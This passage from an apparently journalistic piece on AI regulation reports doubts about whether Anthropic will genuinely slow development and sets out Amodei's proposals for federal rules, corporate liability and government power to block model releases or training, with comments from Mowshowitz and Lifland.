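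Some people also doubt that companies with so much to gain from speed will slow down. After Anthropic's announcement in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the announcement was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic has since delayed a training run and held back releases, which is some evidence against his view. But Anthropic chose how long each delay would last and can end them without asking anyone.

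Amodei doesn't claim that voluntary steps are enough. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz supports him on both points. Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland expects officials to make some disputed decisions with that power because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would still rather they have it than leave companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.
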